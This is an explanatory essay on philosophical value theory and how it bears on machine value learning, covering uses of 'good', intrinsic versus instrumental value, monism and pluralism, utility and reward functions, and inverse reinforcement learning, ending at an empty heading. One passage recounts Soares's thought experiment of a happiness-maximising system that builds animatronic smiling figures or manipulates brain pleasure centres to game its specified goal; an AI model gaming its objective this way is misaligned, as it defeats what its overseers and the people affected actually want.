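# Whether values can be ranked and how value systems are structured: the theory behind machine value learning

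## What are values, and what would a machine have to learn?

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that find out what people care about and act on it, instead of pursuing a goal their designers wrote down. It draws on the philosophical theory of value, which concerns what is good and how good things compare, and on decision theory, which represents preferences as numbers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example that needs both. Alice has an AI assistant that learns her likes and dislikes from her choices. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may simply enjoy them more, in which case the assistant should cook vegetables more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

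More records of Alice's dinners would help, but somebody also has to decide what the records are evidence of. They might show what she enjoys, what she ranks higher, what is good for her, or what is good without qualification. In English, "good" and "value" can refer to any of these, and much of the technical literature is no more precise.

### Four uses of "good"

Mark Schroeder's *Value Theory* (2008, revised 2025), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three meanings of "value theory". The broadest covers moral and political philosophy, aesthetics and anything else with an evaluative side. The narrowest is axiology, the study of which things are good and how good they are. Axiology matters most to consequentialists, who hold that one ought always to do whatever would make things go best. Schroeder prefers a meaning between these two, which covers theoretical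 questions about goodness of every variety, including how goodness relates to notions such as "right" and "ought".

He then sorts claims about goodness into four kinds. "Pleasure is good" is a *value claim*, which attributes goodness to something that comes in amounts, such as pleasure, knowledge or money. "It is good that you came" concerns goodness *simpliciter*, or goodness without qualification, which is the kind traditional utilitarians appeal to. "It is good for him to talk to her" is a *good for* claim, usually about someone's welfare. "That is a good knife" uses "good" *attributively*, as a modifier of "knife", and means that the knife is good as knives go.

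Attributive goodness is the easiest of the four to mistake for a broader kind of goodness. *Supplement to Value Theory* (Schroeder, 2012) points out that Sue may be the better dancer and Huw the better musician, so the two cannot be ranked until someone names the kind of thing they are being judged as. How good a can opener is does not depend on how much it improves the world. Likewise, a person who marks a chatbot's reply as a good reply is judging it as a reply, which leaves open whether things go better because the reply exists.

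Philosophers disagree about how the other kinds fit together, and the disagreement affects what a machine could infer about one kind from evidence of another. On an agglomerative theory, goodness simpliciter is the sum of what is good for everybody, so an assistant that knew what was good for each person would need only a way to add it up. But people also say that sitting in the sun in a certain outfit is not good for a tan line, and nobody wants to include the good of tan lines in the total, so defenders of the theory must explain whose good counts. On a point-of-view theory, what is good for Jack is good from Jack's point of view, and what is good simpliciter is good from the point of view of the universe. Defenders of this theory must explain what a point of view could be if both Jack and the universe have one.

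Philippa Foot thought that when people seem to call something simply good, they mean it is good for some person they have not mentioned. If she is right, there is no total good for a machine to discover beyond what is good for particular people. Paul Ziff and Stephen Finlay go further and hold that all goodness is relative to an end. A "good knife" serves the usual purpose of knives, and something "good for Jack" serves, say, Jack's happiness. One objection is that many moral claims do not sound relative to anybody's purposes. Finlay replies that they are, and that ordinary facts about conversation explain why they seem otherwise.

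Value claims are peculiar in that comparing two goods requires fixing an amount of each. If pleasure and knowledge are both good, as G. E. Moore held, the question of which is better has no clear sense until someone specifies the amounts, such as an evening's pleasure and a term's knowledge of Greek. But if Sue and Huw are both good dancers, we can ask who is better without fixing an amount of dancing.

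Schroeder describes three responses. On a good-first theory, "pleasure is good" means roughly that, other things equal, it is better for there to be more pleasure, so the claim compares states of affairs. On a value-first theory, pleasure belongs on the list of values, and one state of affairs is better than another because it contains more of what is on the list. On the sceptical response, "pleasure is good" is not a special kind of claim. It is a shortened form of "pleasure is good for Jill to experience" in which the speaker generalises beyond Jill and leaves out the verb.

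The first two theories suggest different ways to build a learner. Someone who accepts the good-first theory would collect comparisons between whole states of affairs and infer the list of values from them. On the value-first theory, the builder would look for the list first, and then for the rule by which amounts of each value combine. Either way, it would not be enough to record that Alice thinks health is good and pleasure is good, because a learner with only those two facts could not choose between a healthier dinner and a more enjoyable one for her.

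### Does "good" rest on "better"?

The usual account of "tall" defines it in terms of "taller". A person is tall if she is taller than a standard set by the context, or taller than enough others in a comparison class. We would expect "good" and "better" to work the same way, but moral philosophers often write as if "good" came first and "better" followed from it. Schroeder finds this odd without some reason to think that "good" and "tall" are so different.

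A strong argument against deriving "better" from "good" alone starts with two excellent sprinters, Jon and Jan, of whom Jon is the better. "Jon is a good sprinter" and "Jan is a good sprinter" are equally true, so something else must explain why Jon is better. A natural candidate is a quantity that relates to "better" as height relates to "taller". One state of affairs would then be better than another because it has more value, and value might consist of amounts of things like pleasure and knowledge.

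That step is optional, though, and it assumes more than it seems to. It is not very plausible that one can opener is better than another because it contains more can-opener value. One horror film can be scarier than another, but it is not obvious that the scarier film has more of a substance called scariness. So there can be a fact about which of two things is better without any underlying quantity, and believing in rankings does not commit a person to numbers.

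Whether a ranking is enough depends on whether "good" is explained in terms of "better" or the other way around. "Worse" is just the reverse of "better". If "good" means better than a standard and "bad" means worse than one, then a full list of what is better than what, together with the standard, leaves nothing out. Many moral philosophers have thought that such a list would leave out what is good. Schroeder warns against relying on that intuition, since it may reflect only the need for a standard, which shifts with context.

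Even on his deflationary reading, the standard is an extra piece of information. Suppose an assistant has learned from many comparisons that Alice ranks boiled cabbage above spoiled fish. It knows which dinner is better by her ranking, but it has no grounds for serving the cabbage rather than proposing a third dish, and more comparisons between those two dinners will not provide any.

### What is good, what she values, what she prefers, what she chooses

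So far the subject has been worth, meaning what is good and for whom. What an agent cares about is a psychological matter, and it can differ from what is good. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a person who values smoking because he falsely believes that it barely affects his health. Smoking is among his values even though it is bad for him. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine ought to help him smoke. To consider that question, a machine would have to represent what he values separately from what is good for him.

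De Font-Reaulx represents a value in this psychological sense as an outcome paired with a number for how the agent would judge that outcome if she encountered it. Because the number reflects how she would judge the outcome, she can value things she has never thought about. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to make a choice that shows this. So a person has many values that her past choices don't reveal.

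Preference is comparative. Alice can value both sweetness and health without comparing them, but if she prefers the vegetables, she ranks them above the ice cream. Her preference also fits both of the explanations her assistant is trying to tell apart.

A choice, finally, is an event that depends on what the chooser believes as well as what she prefers. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If we already knew that Ben hates anchovies, the second explanation would be more likely. In his June 2016 *Scientific American* article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives other reasons why people's actions do not always reflect their values, including irrationality, inconsistency, weakness of will and limited powers of computation.

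Technical writers often use these terms interchangeably. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, writes of coding "values (or preferences)" into an agent, and de Font-Reaulx tells readers they can substitute "desire" or "preference" for "value". Researchers who build what they call value-aware agents use "value" differently. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) report that these researchers treat values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose interpretation depends on context. A person's value system is then the weight she gives to each value. This is closer to everyday talk of "our values" than a number attached to every outcome, and it changes the learning task, because the machine must learn both what each concept means in practice and how much weight the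 person gives it.

### From rankings to rewards

Machines need these notions in numerical form. A *utility function* represents a preference ranking by assigning numbers to options. If Ben ranks tuna above bread and bread above anchovies, and only the order matters, the function can assign them 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 7 and 0. In a *cardinal* utility function, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also represent how much more he values one option than another.

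Most of life involves sequences of choices, and the standard model for these is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. Alice's dinners are a small example, with two states, well and ill, and two actions, eating vegetables and eating ice cream. Suppose she will be well the next day with probability 0.9 if she eats vegetables and 0.6 if she eats ice cream, whatever her state today.

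A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or step, and the agent's task is to maximise the total or average over time. For example, Alice could receive 1 for each day she is well and 0 for each day she is ill, with no reward for taste.

The *expected return* of a state is the reward to be expected from that state onwards. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the expected return of state *s* is

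$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

where *r* is the reward function and *s*ₜ the state on day *t*. With γ at 0.9, a well Alice who always eats vegetables has an expected return of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, the 9 being the sum of the discount factors for all later days. If she always eats ice cream it is 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.4. Marklund and colleagues use the long-run average reward instead, which here comes to 0.9 for vegetables and 0.6 for ice cream. Either way she should eat the vegetables, though the reward function contains nothing about them.

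In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour from rewards, a state's "value" is its expected return. The name is unfortunate because expected return is neither the state's worth nor how much anyone cares about it for its own sake.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined *inverse reinforcement learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In Russell's illustration, a robot watches someone's morning routine and learns the value of coffee to that person. The reward function can carry over to new circumstances, such as a kitchen with a different coffee machine, where a robot that had only copied the routine would fail. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition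 of the task".

Both halves of the definition are hard to satisfy. People seldom behave optimally, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that the problem is ill-posed because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of 1 for each plate of vegetables would explain Alice's dinners just as well as a reward for health.

### Writing values down and learning them

For most of its history, the field assumed that the designer would supply the objective and the machine would do the rest. Russell calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. It works in artificial settings such as chess, but he argues that elsewhere people have very little chance of stating an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue whatever objective it is given.

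The fullest argument that nobody could write human values down comes from Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of its examples is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and posture, and then to have a more powerful system produce as much recognised happiness as possible. The best way to do that, Soares argues, is to manufacture vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. The goal mentions how many happy-looking things there are, and leaves out their size and their moral worth. A strong optimiser therefore pushes size and worth to whatever extreme allows the highest count. Requiring real humans blocks one route, and the system then takes the nearest route still open, such as direct manipulation of the brain's pleasure centres. (Hibbard later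 acknowledged the flaw.)

The general conclusion that specifying values by hand is "difficult if not impossible" also depends on the premise that human values are complex and fragile, so that failure along a single dimension could destroy nearly everything of worth. Soares assumes this premise and does not defend it. If values were less fragile, a rough specification might be enough.

His alternative is an indirect approach. People can train a system to spot cats in a video even though nobody can write a formal rule for doing so. Perhaps they could train one to recognise good outcomes in the same way.

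The idea was a few years old by then. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, proposals for putting human values into a machine, such as Coherent Extrapolated Volition, date mostly from about 2004 to 2010. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the learning version a formal shape. He argued that a reinforcement learner has only one goal, to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. In its place he defined *value learners*, agents that begin without knowing the right utility function and treat their experience as evidence about it. Such an agent picks the action

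$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where *h* is a possible history of observations and actions, *U* a candidate utility function, and *P*(*U* | *h*) the probability that *U* is the right one given that history. The post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Say the drone puts the chance of "work" at 0.7, and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to the office then has an expected utility of 0.7. Finding out where the customer is and flying there has an expected utility of 1, less the cost of finding out. Uncertainty about the goal gives the drone a reason to look for evidence.

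Russell built the same uncertainty into three principles for designing machines. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are; and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The second principle matters most, because a machine that is unsure what people want has some reason to let them switch it off. If they reach for the switch, that is evidence that it is about to do something they do not want. In the *Scientific American* article three years earlier, the first two principles were about human *values*, and the third was about learning those values from people's choices. Russell does not comment on the change, but "preferences" is narrower and fits the mathematics better.

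Even when a machine learns its values, the designer must still specify some things in advance. Dewey's agents can learn any utility function, but only after someone specifies what counts as evidence about it. Soares finds the same requirement in the example of a machine trained to produce diamond. The programmers label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then adopts a model of physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons. This model contains no "atoms", so the machine can no longer identify what the labels referred to.

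The designer also fixes the form that an answer can take. Dewey's learner assigns probabilities to utility functions, and inverse reinforcement learning searches among reward functions. If Alice ranks neither of two options above the other but does not regard them as equally good, no single utility function can represent her preferences exactly. Dewey's learner would still settle on one utility function if the evidence favoured it over the other candidates.

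## What is the difference between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means?

Suppose Alice eats vegetables only for her health. We could ask what is good about health, and if she says that it lets her work and see her friends, we could ask what is good about those. Most philosophers think such questions must stop at things that are good for their own sake, which are traditionally said to have *intrinsic value*. Alice's vegetables have only *instrumental value*, because they are good for what they lead to.

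Only some uses of "good" allow the distinction. Schroeder notes that it makes no sense to say that something is a good can opener, but only instrumentally. It does make sense to say that money is good, but only instrumentally. The distinction may also apply to what is good for a person, since vitamins may be good for Jack only because of what they do for him.

### The regress argument

Schroeder gives the usual example of money, which is good because it buys televisions and houses near desirable schools. These may be good only because they lead to exciting football Sundays and adequate educations, which may in turn be good only for what they lead to. Eventually, the argument goes, something must be good in its own right.

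Michael Zimmerman and Ben Bradley explain in their June 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) that if one thing derives its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, the chain must reach something whose goodness is the source of all the rest. Similarly, a chain of borrowers who each pass on a loan contains no money unless someone had money to begin with.

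If that is right, every chain of means leads to at least one thing that is good for its own sake, but the chains need not all lead to the same thing. One might lead from money to pleasure, and another from money to knowledge. So a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, needs a further argument for that claim.

It is also unclear what kind of goodness the last link has. Someone who says "being healthy just is a good way to be" may mean only that health is good for the person who has it. Zimmerman and Bradley imagine that John is a villain. His health is good for him, and that goodness may not derive from anything else, but we might still deny that it is good in the moral sense for which they reserve the term "intrinsic value".

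The argument also doesn't show that anything good for its own sake ever exists. Suppose an aspirin prevents a pain from starting, and nothing else that is good or bad for its own sake ever happens. Taking the aspirin was still instrumentally good. The argument supports only a claim about concepts, namely that calling something a means relates it to something that is, or would be, good or bad for its own sake.

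The argument is weaker still as a claim about what people care about. A man could work to pay for his car and keep the car to get to work, even if we might think his life had gone wrong. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, treats the difference between the two attitudes as a separate question. He objects that many answers rule out particular views about what is valuable, and looks for a more neutral answer in the valuer's desires and will.

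### Means, parts and signs

A thing can be good for the sake of something else without causing it. In Schroeder's example, a latte causes you to feel pleasure, and feeling that pleasure may be part of what being happy consists in. The latte is then a means to happiness in the ordinary sense, while the pleasure has *constitutive value*. Schroeder counts both as instrumental in a broad sense, since both are ways of getting something of intrinsic value. The difference matters when we look for substitutes. Another drink with the same effect could replace the latte, but if happiness consists in pleasure, nothing could produce happiness without pleasure.

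Zimmerman and Bradley describe other ways something can derive its goodness from something else. A medical test result can be good because it indicates good health, although it doesn't cause good health. Lending your home to a struggling artist can be good because of the opportunity it gives him, even if he squanders it. They call all such derived goodness *extrinsic value*, and instrumental value is one kind of it.

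In one sense, extrinsic value does not add to the value in the world. If something is good only as a means to an end, we lose nothing when we find a more direct way to reach that end without it. If Alice could stay just as healthy without the vegetables, and they did nothing else for her or anyone else, a world without them would be no worse.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

So far this section has contrasted "good for its own sake" only with "good for the sake of something else". Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that philosophers had treated two distinctions as one. The first is about how we value a thing, as an end or as a means. The second is about whether its goodness comes from the thing itself or from some other source. She called value as an end *final* value and kept "intrinsic" for goodness that a thing has in itself.

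Suppose a song is good only because people enjoy it. Someone who confuses the two contrasts will conclude that the song is merely a means to pleasure, but Korsgaard's distinction lets us say that people value the song as an end, on the condition that they enjoy it. She defended Kant's view that rational choice can make a thing good, against Moore's view that final goodness is independent of anybody's interest.

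By 2016 Parsons, in *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, could call the two distinctions commonplace. The words remain unsettled. Schroeder, and Zimmerman and Bradley, go on using "intrinsic value" for value that a thing has for its own sake, and add that this is not meant to settle whether such value rests on the thing's intrinsic properties. (Being round is an intrinsic property, and being loved is not.)

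In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen identify a gap in Korsgaard's own argument for separating the contrasts. The "source" of a thing's value might be the features that make it good, or it might be whatever gives those features their importance. They compare this to chess, where a move is legal because of how the pieces stand on the board, but would not be legal if people had not adopted the rules. In the same way, Alice's desires might give sweetness its value, even though she desires it simply for how it tastes. Its value would then come from her desires but still depend on its intrinsic properties.

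In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), Moore held that any intrinsic value must be objective. But he complained that people confuse the two, since a value can be objective without being intrinsic. For example, whether a key is any good is an objective matter, but it depends on the lock.

Korsgaard also suggested that if we trace the conditions of a thing's goodness back far enough, we must reach something unconditionally good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this regress doesn't work, because a condition of goodness need not itself be good, whereas in a regress of means, goodness passes from one link to the next. Korsgaard later gave up the assumption that whatever confers value must already have it.

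### A pen, a dress and a wilderness

Shelly Kagan argues that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, his order freeing the slaves in the rebel states. The pen was once a means to a great good but no longer serves that purpose. Kagan suggests that because of this history we could now reasonably value the pen for its own sake, and that the world would be poorer without it. An identical pen from the same maker would not have this value.

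Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give a dress that belonged to Princess Diana as an example of something valued for its own sake. One could object that admirers value the dress as a means to a connection with her, but a wish for connection may explain how they came to value it without being what they value it for. A better example, which they take from John O'Neill, is a wilderness valued because no human has touched it. People may go on valuing it even if they could never visit, so they can't be valuing it as a means of contact.

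Korsgaard argues that people can value a luxurious instrument partly for its own sake, on the condition that it is useful. In one of her examples, people who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas were warmer, but nobody would care about coats if human beings did not get cold.

Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* (2016) that these famous examples fail by their defenders' own standards. On one of the defenders' accounts, a thing is valuable for its own sake only if its value does not derive from the value of anything else. Kagan says that the pen is valuable because of its instrumental role, but it had instrumental value only because freeing the slaves was valuable, so its value derives from the value of something else. The dress's value depends on the value of Diana's life and actions, since its value would be different if she had been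 a villain. Tucker makes parallel arguments against two other accounts and concludes that the objects have sentimental value.

His argument relies on a broad sense of "because", in which a thing's value derives from anything that helps explain that value. Anyone persuaded by Korsgaard will reject this, since she argued that a condition of a thing's value need not be what we value it for. Tucker considers one narrower sense, in which a value is derivative only if it depends *entirely* on the value of other things. He objects that an ordinary knife would then have non-derivative value, since its usefulness depends partly on its shape. So the defenders still need a test that counts the pen's value as non-derivative without doing the same for the knife's.

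### Does a state of affairs have the value instead?

W. D. Ross would have agreed that something in these cases is valuable, but denied that it is the object. He thought that only facts are good for their own sake. A fact is a state of affairs that is actually the case, such as *that a wilderness untouched by humans exists*. The wilderness is untouched only in relation to people, but this relation is part of the state of affairs. The value of the state of affairs therefore depends on what it contains, and a thing's relations to other things never make it good for its own sake.

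Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the order of explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, they say, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that anyone can identify the right state of affairs for the dress. It might be that the dress exists, that it continues to exist, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. People can treasure the dress and want to preserve it without believing that the world is better for containing it. Ingmar Persson suggested to them that the valuable state of affairs is that the dress belonged to Diana, but it would be strange to consider that state of affairs valuable.

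Some philosophers trace the appeal of Ross's view to an assumption about what valuing is. If being valuable means being worth preferring, and preferences are between states of affairs, such as eating an apple and eating an orange, then only states of affairs can be valuable. But people also value things and other people by cherishing, admiring and protecting them.

Their claim about the order of explanation is less secure. Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, considers a person, Jane, who is assumed to be valuable in herself. Her being mildly happy for ten seconds is worth less than her being extremely happy for ten years. If both states of affairs got their value from Jane, this difference would be hard to explain, because she is equally a part of each. She is also equally a part of her being miserable for ten years, which is not good at all. Bradley concludes that neither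 Jane's value nor the value of such states of affairs derives from the other.

Tucker adds a worry about double counting in *From an Axiological Standpoint* (2019). Suppose Linus and Sally's friendship is good only if it makes them happy. We could attribute the value to the friendship, or to the wider state of affairs in which they are friends and their friendship makes them happy. If we counted both, every conditional good would bring a second, unconditional good with it. Tucker prefers to attribute the value to the wider state of affairs, because it contains everything needed to explain that value. This is a bigger problem for Kagan, who thinks that the pen makes the world richer, than for someone who values the dress without adding its value to the world's.

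In their 2025 revision, Zimmerman and Bradley still describe considerable debate about what kinds of things can be good for their own sake. Even philosophers who agree that there is only one such kind disagree about which it is. Roderick Chisholm chose states of affairs. These need not obtain, so everyone's being happy could be good even though not everyone is happy. In a 2024 paper that the revision discusses, Tucker sides with Ross against abstract candidates. On this view, states of affairs, if they are abstract, can model good things, but the good things themselves exist in space and time, as lives do.

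### Must it rest on intrinsic properties?

According to Schroeder, an argument behind these disputes supports the use of the word "intrinsic". Suppose a thing is good only because of its relation to something else. Then the relation must be good for its own sake, and the thing is good only because the relation could not exist without it, so the thing is not good for its own sake. It would follow that whatever is good for its own sake is good because of its intrinsic properties.

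Schroeder calls the premise highly controversial. That a thing is good *because of* a relation does not imply that the relation is what is good. A red patch on someone's arm is a sunburn only because of its relation to the sun, but the sunburn is the patch, not the relation. The premise resembles a more general assumption that Schroeder also questions, that we can explain why something is valuable only by pointing to something more basic that is valuable. Some philosophers hold that to be good is to be correctly desired. They can explain why pleasure is good by saying that it is correct to desire it, without appealing to a further good. So the examples are worth considering, though this does not prove that the pen is good for its own sake.

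In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore proposed finding out what is intrinsically good by considering which things we would judge to be good if they existed by themselves, "in absolute isolation". He thought clear-headed people who did this could not remain hedonists. A hedonist has to say that a world containing only pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities, and Moore found this absurd.

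The test works fairly well for pleasure, but it cannot settle whether things are valuable because of their relations to other things. If Lincoln's pen existed alone in the universe, it would never have been Lincoln's, so we would judge it to be an ordinary pen. Kagan already agrees that without its history it would probably have no value for its own sake. A wilderness that existed alone, however, would still be untouched by humans, so it could pass the test even if that relation was the whole reason for its value. Elizabeth Anderson complained that Moore's method hides goods such as justice, meaningful work and athletic achievement, which are hard to imagine apart from a society. Moore himself insisted that a whole may be worth more than the sum of its parts, so judging a thing alone may not show what it adds to a life.

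Chisholm tried to turn the test into a definition. He proposed, roughly, that a state of affairs is intrinsically good if its goodness could be the only goodness in the world. After Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee found faults in the details, he based the definition on what someone could contemplate alone instead of what could exist alone. On his revised account, a state of affairs is intrinsically good if a favourable attitude is fitting when we consider it by itself, apart from its circumstances and consequences.

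Definitions of this kind have their own counterexamples. If a demon were going to make you suffer severely unless you valued him for his own sake, you would have an excellent reason to value him, but he would not be good. Excluding this case requires saying which reasons are of the right kind, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that. Krister Bykvist raises the reverse problem with the state of affairs in which there are happy egrets and nobody to welcome that fact. It seems good, but nobody could welcome it, because if anyone were there to do so, the state of affairs would be a different one.

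### One concept or two?

Bradley suspects that many of these disputes rest on a misunderstanding. He contrasts "Mooreans", who attribute intrinsic value mainly to states of affairs, with "Kantians", who attribute it to people and sometimes to animals and objects. The two groups' typical answers differ so much that he doubts they are discussing the same concept.

| Question | Typical Moorean answer | Typical Kantian answer |
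|---|---|---|
| What has intrinsic value? | States of affairs or facts | People, animals, perhaps objects |
| Does it come in degrees? | Yes | No |
| Can it be negative? | Yes | No |
| Does more of it make the world better? | Yes, other things equal | Not necessarily |
| How should we respond to it? | Promote it | Respect it |

Bradley compares the disagreement about whether intrinsic value comes in degrees to meeting someone who says that everything with mass has the same mass. We would suspect that he was not talking about mass. The two sides also use the concept for different purposes. Mooreans want to rank lives, outcomes and worlds from best to worst, which requires value to come in degrees. Kantians want to explain why there are things we may not do to a person. If Kantians meant Moorean value, they would have to conclude that we ought to bring as many people of good will into the world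 as possible, which they do not believe.

A single moral theory can use both concepts. Bradley's example is the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who says that a living thing has "inherent worth" if its good deserves everyone's consideration and the realisation of its good has intrinsic value. Taylor assigns inherent worth to the living thing and intrinsic value to its flourishing.

Zimmerman and Bradley read Kant this way in their encyclopedia article. Kant says rational beings have a dignity "above all price", which sounds like infinite value. If this were value in Moore's sense, any world with rational beings in it, including ours, would be as good as a world can be, and Kant rejected that conclusion. Zimmerman and Bradley think he was discussing how we ought to behave towards rational beings. Because Bradley co-wrote the article, it isn't independent support for his 2006 paper, but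 the argument from Kant's other commitments is good.

The proposal explains the disagreement about persons better than the disagreement about Lincoln's pen. Bradley suggests that the pen might deserve special treatment without making the world better. But Kagan, who is not a Kantian, says outright that destroying the pen would reduce the value of the world, so he and the Mooreans are giving different answers to the same question. The pen doesn't fit the Kantian view well either. Tucker points out in his 2019 paper that if the value of persons has no degrees, and the pen has the same kind of value, then the pen is worth as much as a person. He infers that the pen's value must be of some third kind.

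### Doubts about intrinsic value

Some philosophers think that nothing is good for its own sake, or that the idea makes no sense. Denying that value judgements are true or false does not by itself commit someone to either view. On the simplest emotivist view, for instance, "pleasure is good" means something like "hooray for pleasure!", but an emotivist still has to distinguish cheering for pleasure for its own sake from cheering for money because of what it buys.

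John Dewey doubted the distinction on pragmatist grounds. He argued that the solution to one problem becomes the source of the next, and that an end in one context is a means in another, so it is a mistake to look for a timeless list of ends. This is a fair warning about lists, but we still need the distinction to describe how ends change. For example, a student might learn Greek for its own sake this year and use it to earn a living next year, so that her end becomes a means.

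Monroe Beardsley went further and argued in 1965 that all value is extrinsic. He rejected the regress argument, denying that something can have extrinsic value only if something else has intrinsic value. His main reason was that the concept of intrinsic value has no application, because even if something had such value, we could not know it, and so it could play no part in our reasoning. Zimmerman and Bradley answer that not knowing whether anything has intrinsic value would not show that nothing does. They add that even if nothing did, something still could, which is enough to make the concept legitimate. But this does not help us find anything the concept applies to, and the weaknesses of the isolation test suggest that Beardsley had a point about how hard that is.

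He also gave an example that is hard to fit with the regress argument. He thought a rare stamp is valuable because it is rare, not for the sake of anything else. But he would not call it valuable for its own sake, because the post office could take its value away by printing a few hundred million more. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that he is assuming that value for its own sake must rest on intrinsic properties. They admit, though, that some values might be neither for a thing's own sake nor for the sake of something else. A chain of means could then end at something that was not good for its own sake.

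Peter Geach objected that "good" is always attributive, as it is in "a good knife", and that Moore was wrong to treat it as a free-standing predicate like "yellow". We can infer "this is a yellow animal" from "this is a yellow bird" and "a bird is an animal", but we cannot infer "she is a good person" from "she is a good singer" and "a singer is a person". Zimmerman replied that Geach's tests are less straightforward than they look, and that Moore's intrinsic value is a particular kind of moral goodness, so defending it does not require claiming that anything is "just plain good".

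The 2025 revision covers recent work on this argument. Mahrad Almotahari and Adam Hosein revived Geach's challenge in 2015 with new linguistic evidence. Poppy Mankowitz answered in 2024 that the evidence favours Moore, because "good" has a moral sense that is not relative to any kind, standard or end.

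## Is there one basic value or many, and how do they combine?

Even if every chain of means ends in something good for its own sake, different chains may end in different things. *Monists* hold that there is only one basic intrinsic value, and *pluralists* that there are several. Monists and pluralists can still agree about which things are worth having. John Stuart Mill and G. E. Moore both thought knowledge was valuable, but Schroeder notes that Mill was committed to valuing it only for what it leads to, while Moore counted it as a basic value.

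Jeremy Bentham is the clearest example of a monist. He held that only pleasure is good for its own sake, so if the game of pushpin gives as much pleasure as poetry, it is just as good. Mill agreed that happiness is the only good, but thought intellectual pleasures are better in kind than bodily ones. It is unclear whether this makes him a pluralist, because he may have meant either that higher pleasures contribute more to a single value, happiness, or that higher and lower pleasures are two separate values. To rank two pleasures, Mill would ask people who have experienced both which they prefer. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), finds a similar ambiguity in this test. If the judges' preference is only evidence of which pleasure is better, there could be two values, but if it makes that pleasure better, the only basic value is being preferred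 by such judges.

Moore was a pluralist about good things but a monist about goodness. He thought pleasure and knowledge are both good because they have the same simple property, goodness, in different amounts. So a person can have many values and still believe in a single quantity for comparing them. Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that there is any such property. She thought a good fountain pen and a good logic book are good in different ways, with no further property of goodness in common.

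Schroeder separates three disputes between monists and pluralists. The first is whether a list of several values leaves something unexplained. The second is whether monists must deny that familiar goods are always good. The third is whether pluralism leads to gaps, which are pairs of options where neither is better and the two are not equally good.

### Why these values and not others?

A monist can ask a pluralist why pleasure and knowledge are both basic values. One answer is that both contribute to something more basic, such as well-being, but then neither is basic. The pluralist seems to have either missed the real basic value or left the list unexplained.

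This argument assumes that only a further value can explain why something is valuable. Schroeder rejects that assumption, as he did in the dispute about intrinsic properties. On his view, a pluralist may say that pleasure and knowledge are both good because it is correct to desire each of them. The monist also has to stop explaining somewhere. If nobody needs to explain why pleasure is good, it is hard to see why a pluralist may not stop at two values.

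A monist can still argue that a shorter list of basic values makes a simpler theory. Patricia Marino replied in 2015 that an explanation with fewer principles is not always a better one. If there are several basic values, the explanation that mentions all of them is the true one. This is right, but it doesn't help us find out whether there are several.

Some of monism's simplicity may also be only verbal. Mason points out that "well-being" could be a name for a group of things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. Someone who says that only well-being matters would then be a pluralist who uses one word for several values. Ruth Chang adds that the simpler the monist makes the good, the harder it is to account for the complexity of real choices, but a more complex good starts to look like several goods.

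A more substantial way to unify different goods is to find a structure they share. In his survey *Value Theory*, Thomas Hurka finds one in knowledge and achievement. When we know something, our minds match the world, and when we achieve something, we make the world match our goals. Both also seem more valuable when they are organised hierarchically, as when a scientist uses one law to explain many phenomena, or a person's plan for her life organises many smaller projects.

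Moral virtue is harder to include. Aristotle thought that developing human rationality entails being virtuous, but carrying out a complex plan to hurt many people may take as much rationality as carrying out one to help them. Pain is also hard to include, since it seems bad even when it doesn't interfere with a person's reason. Hurka concludes that the most plausible theories of this kind may have to be pluralistic.

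### Is knowledge always good?

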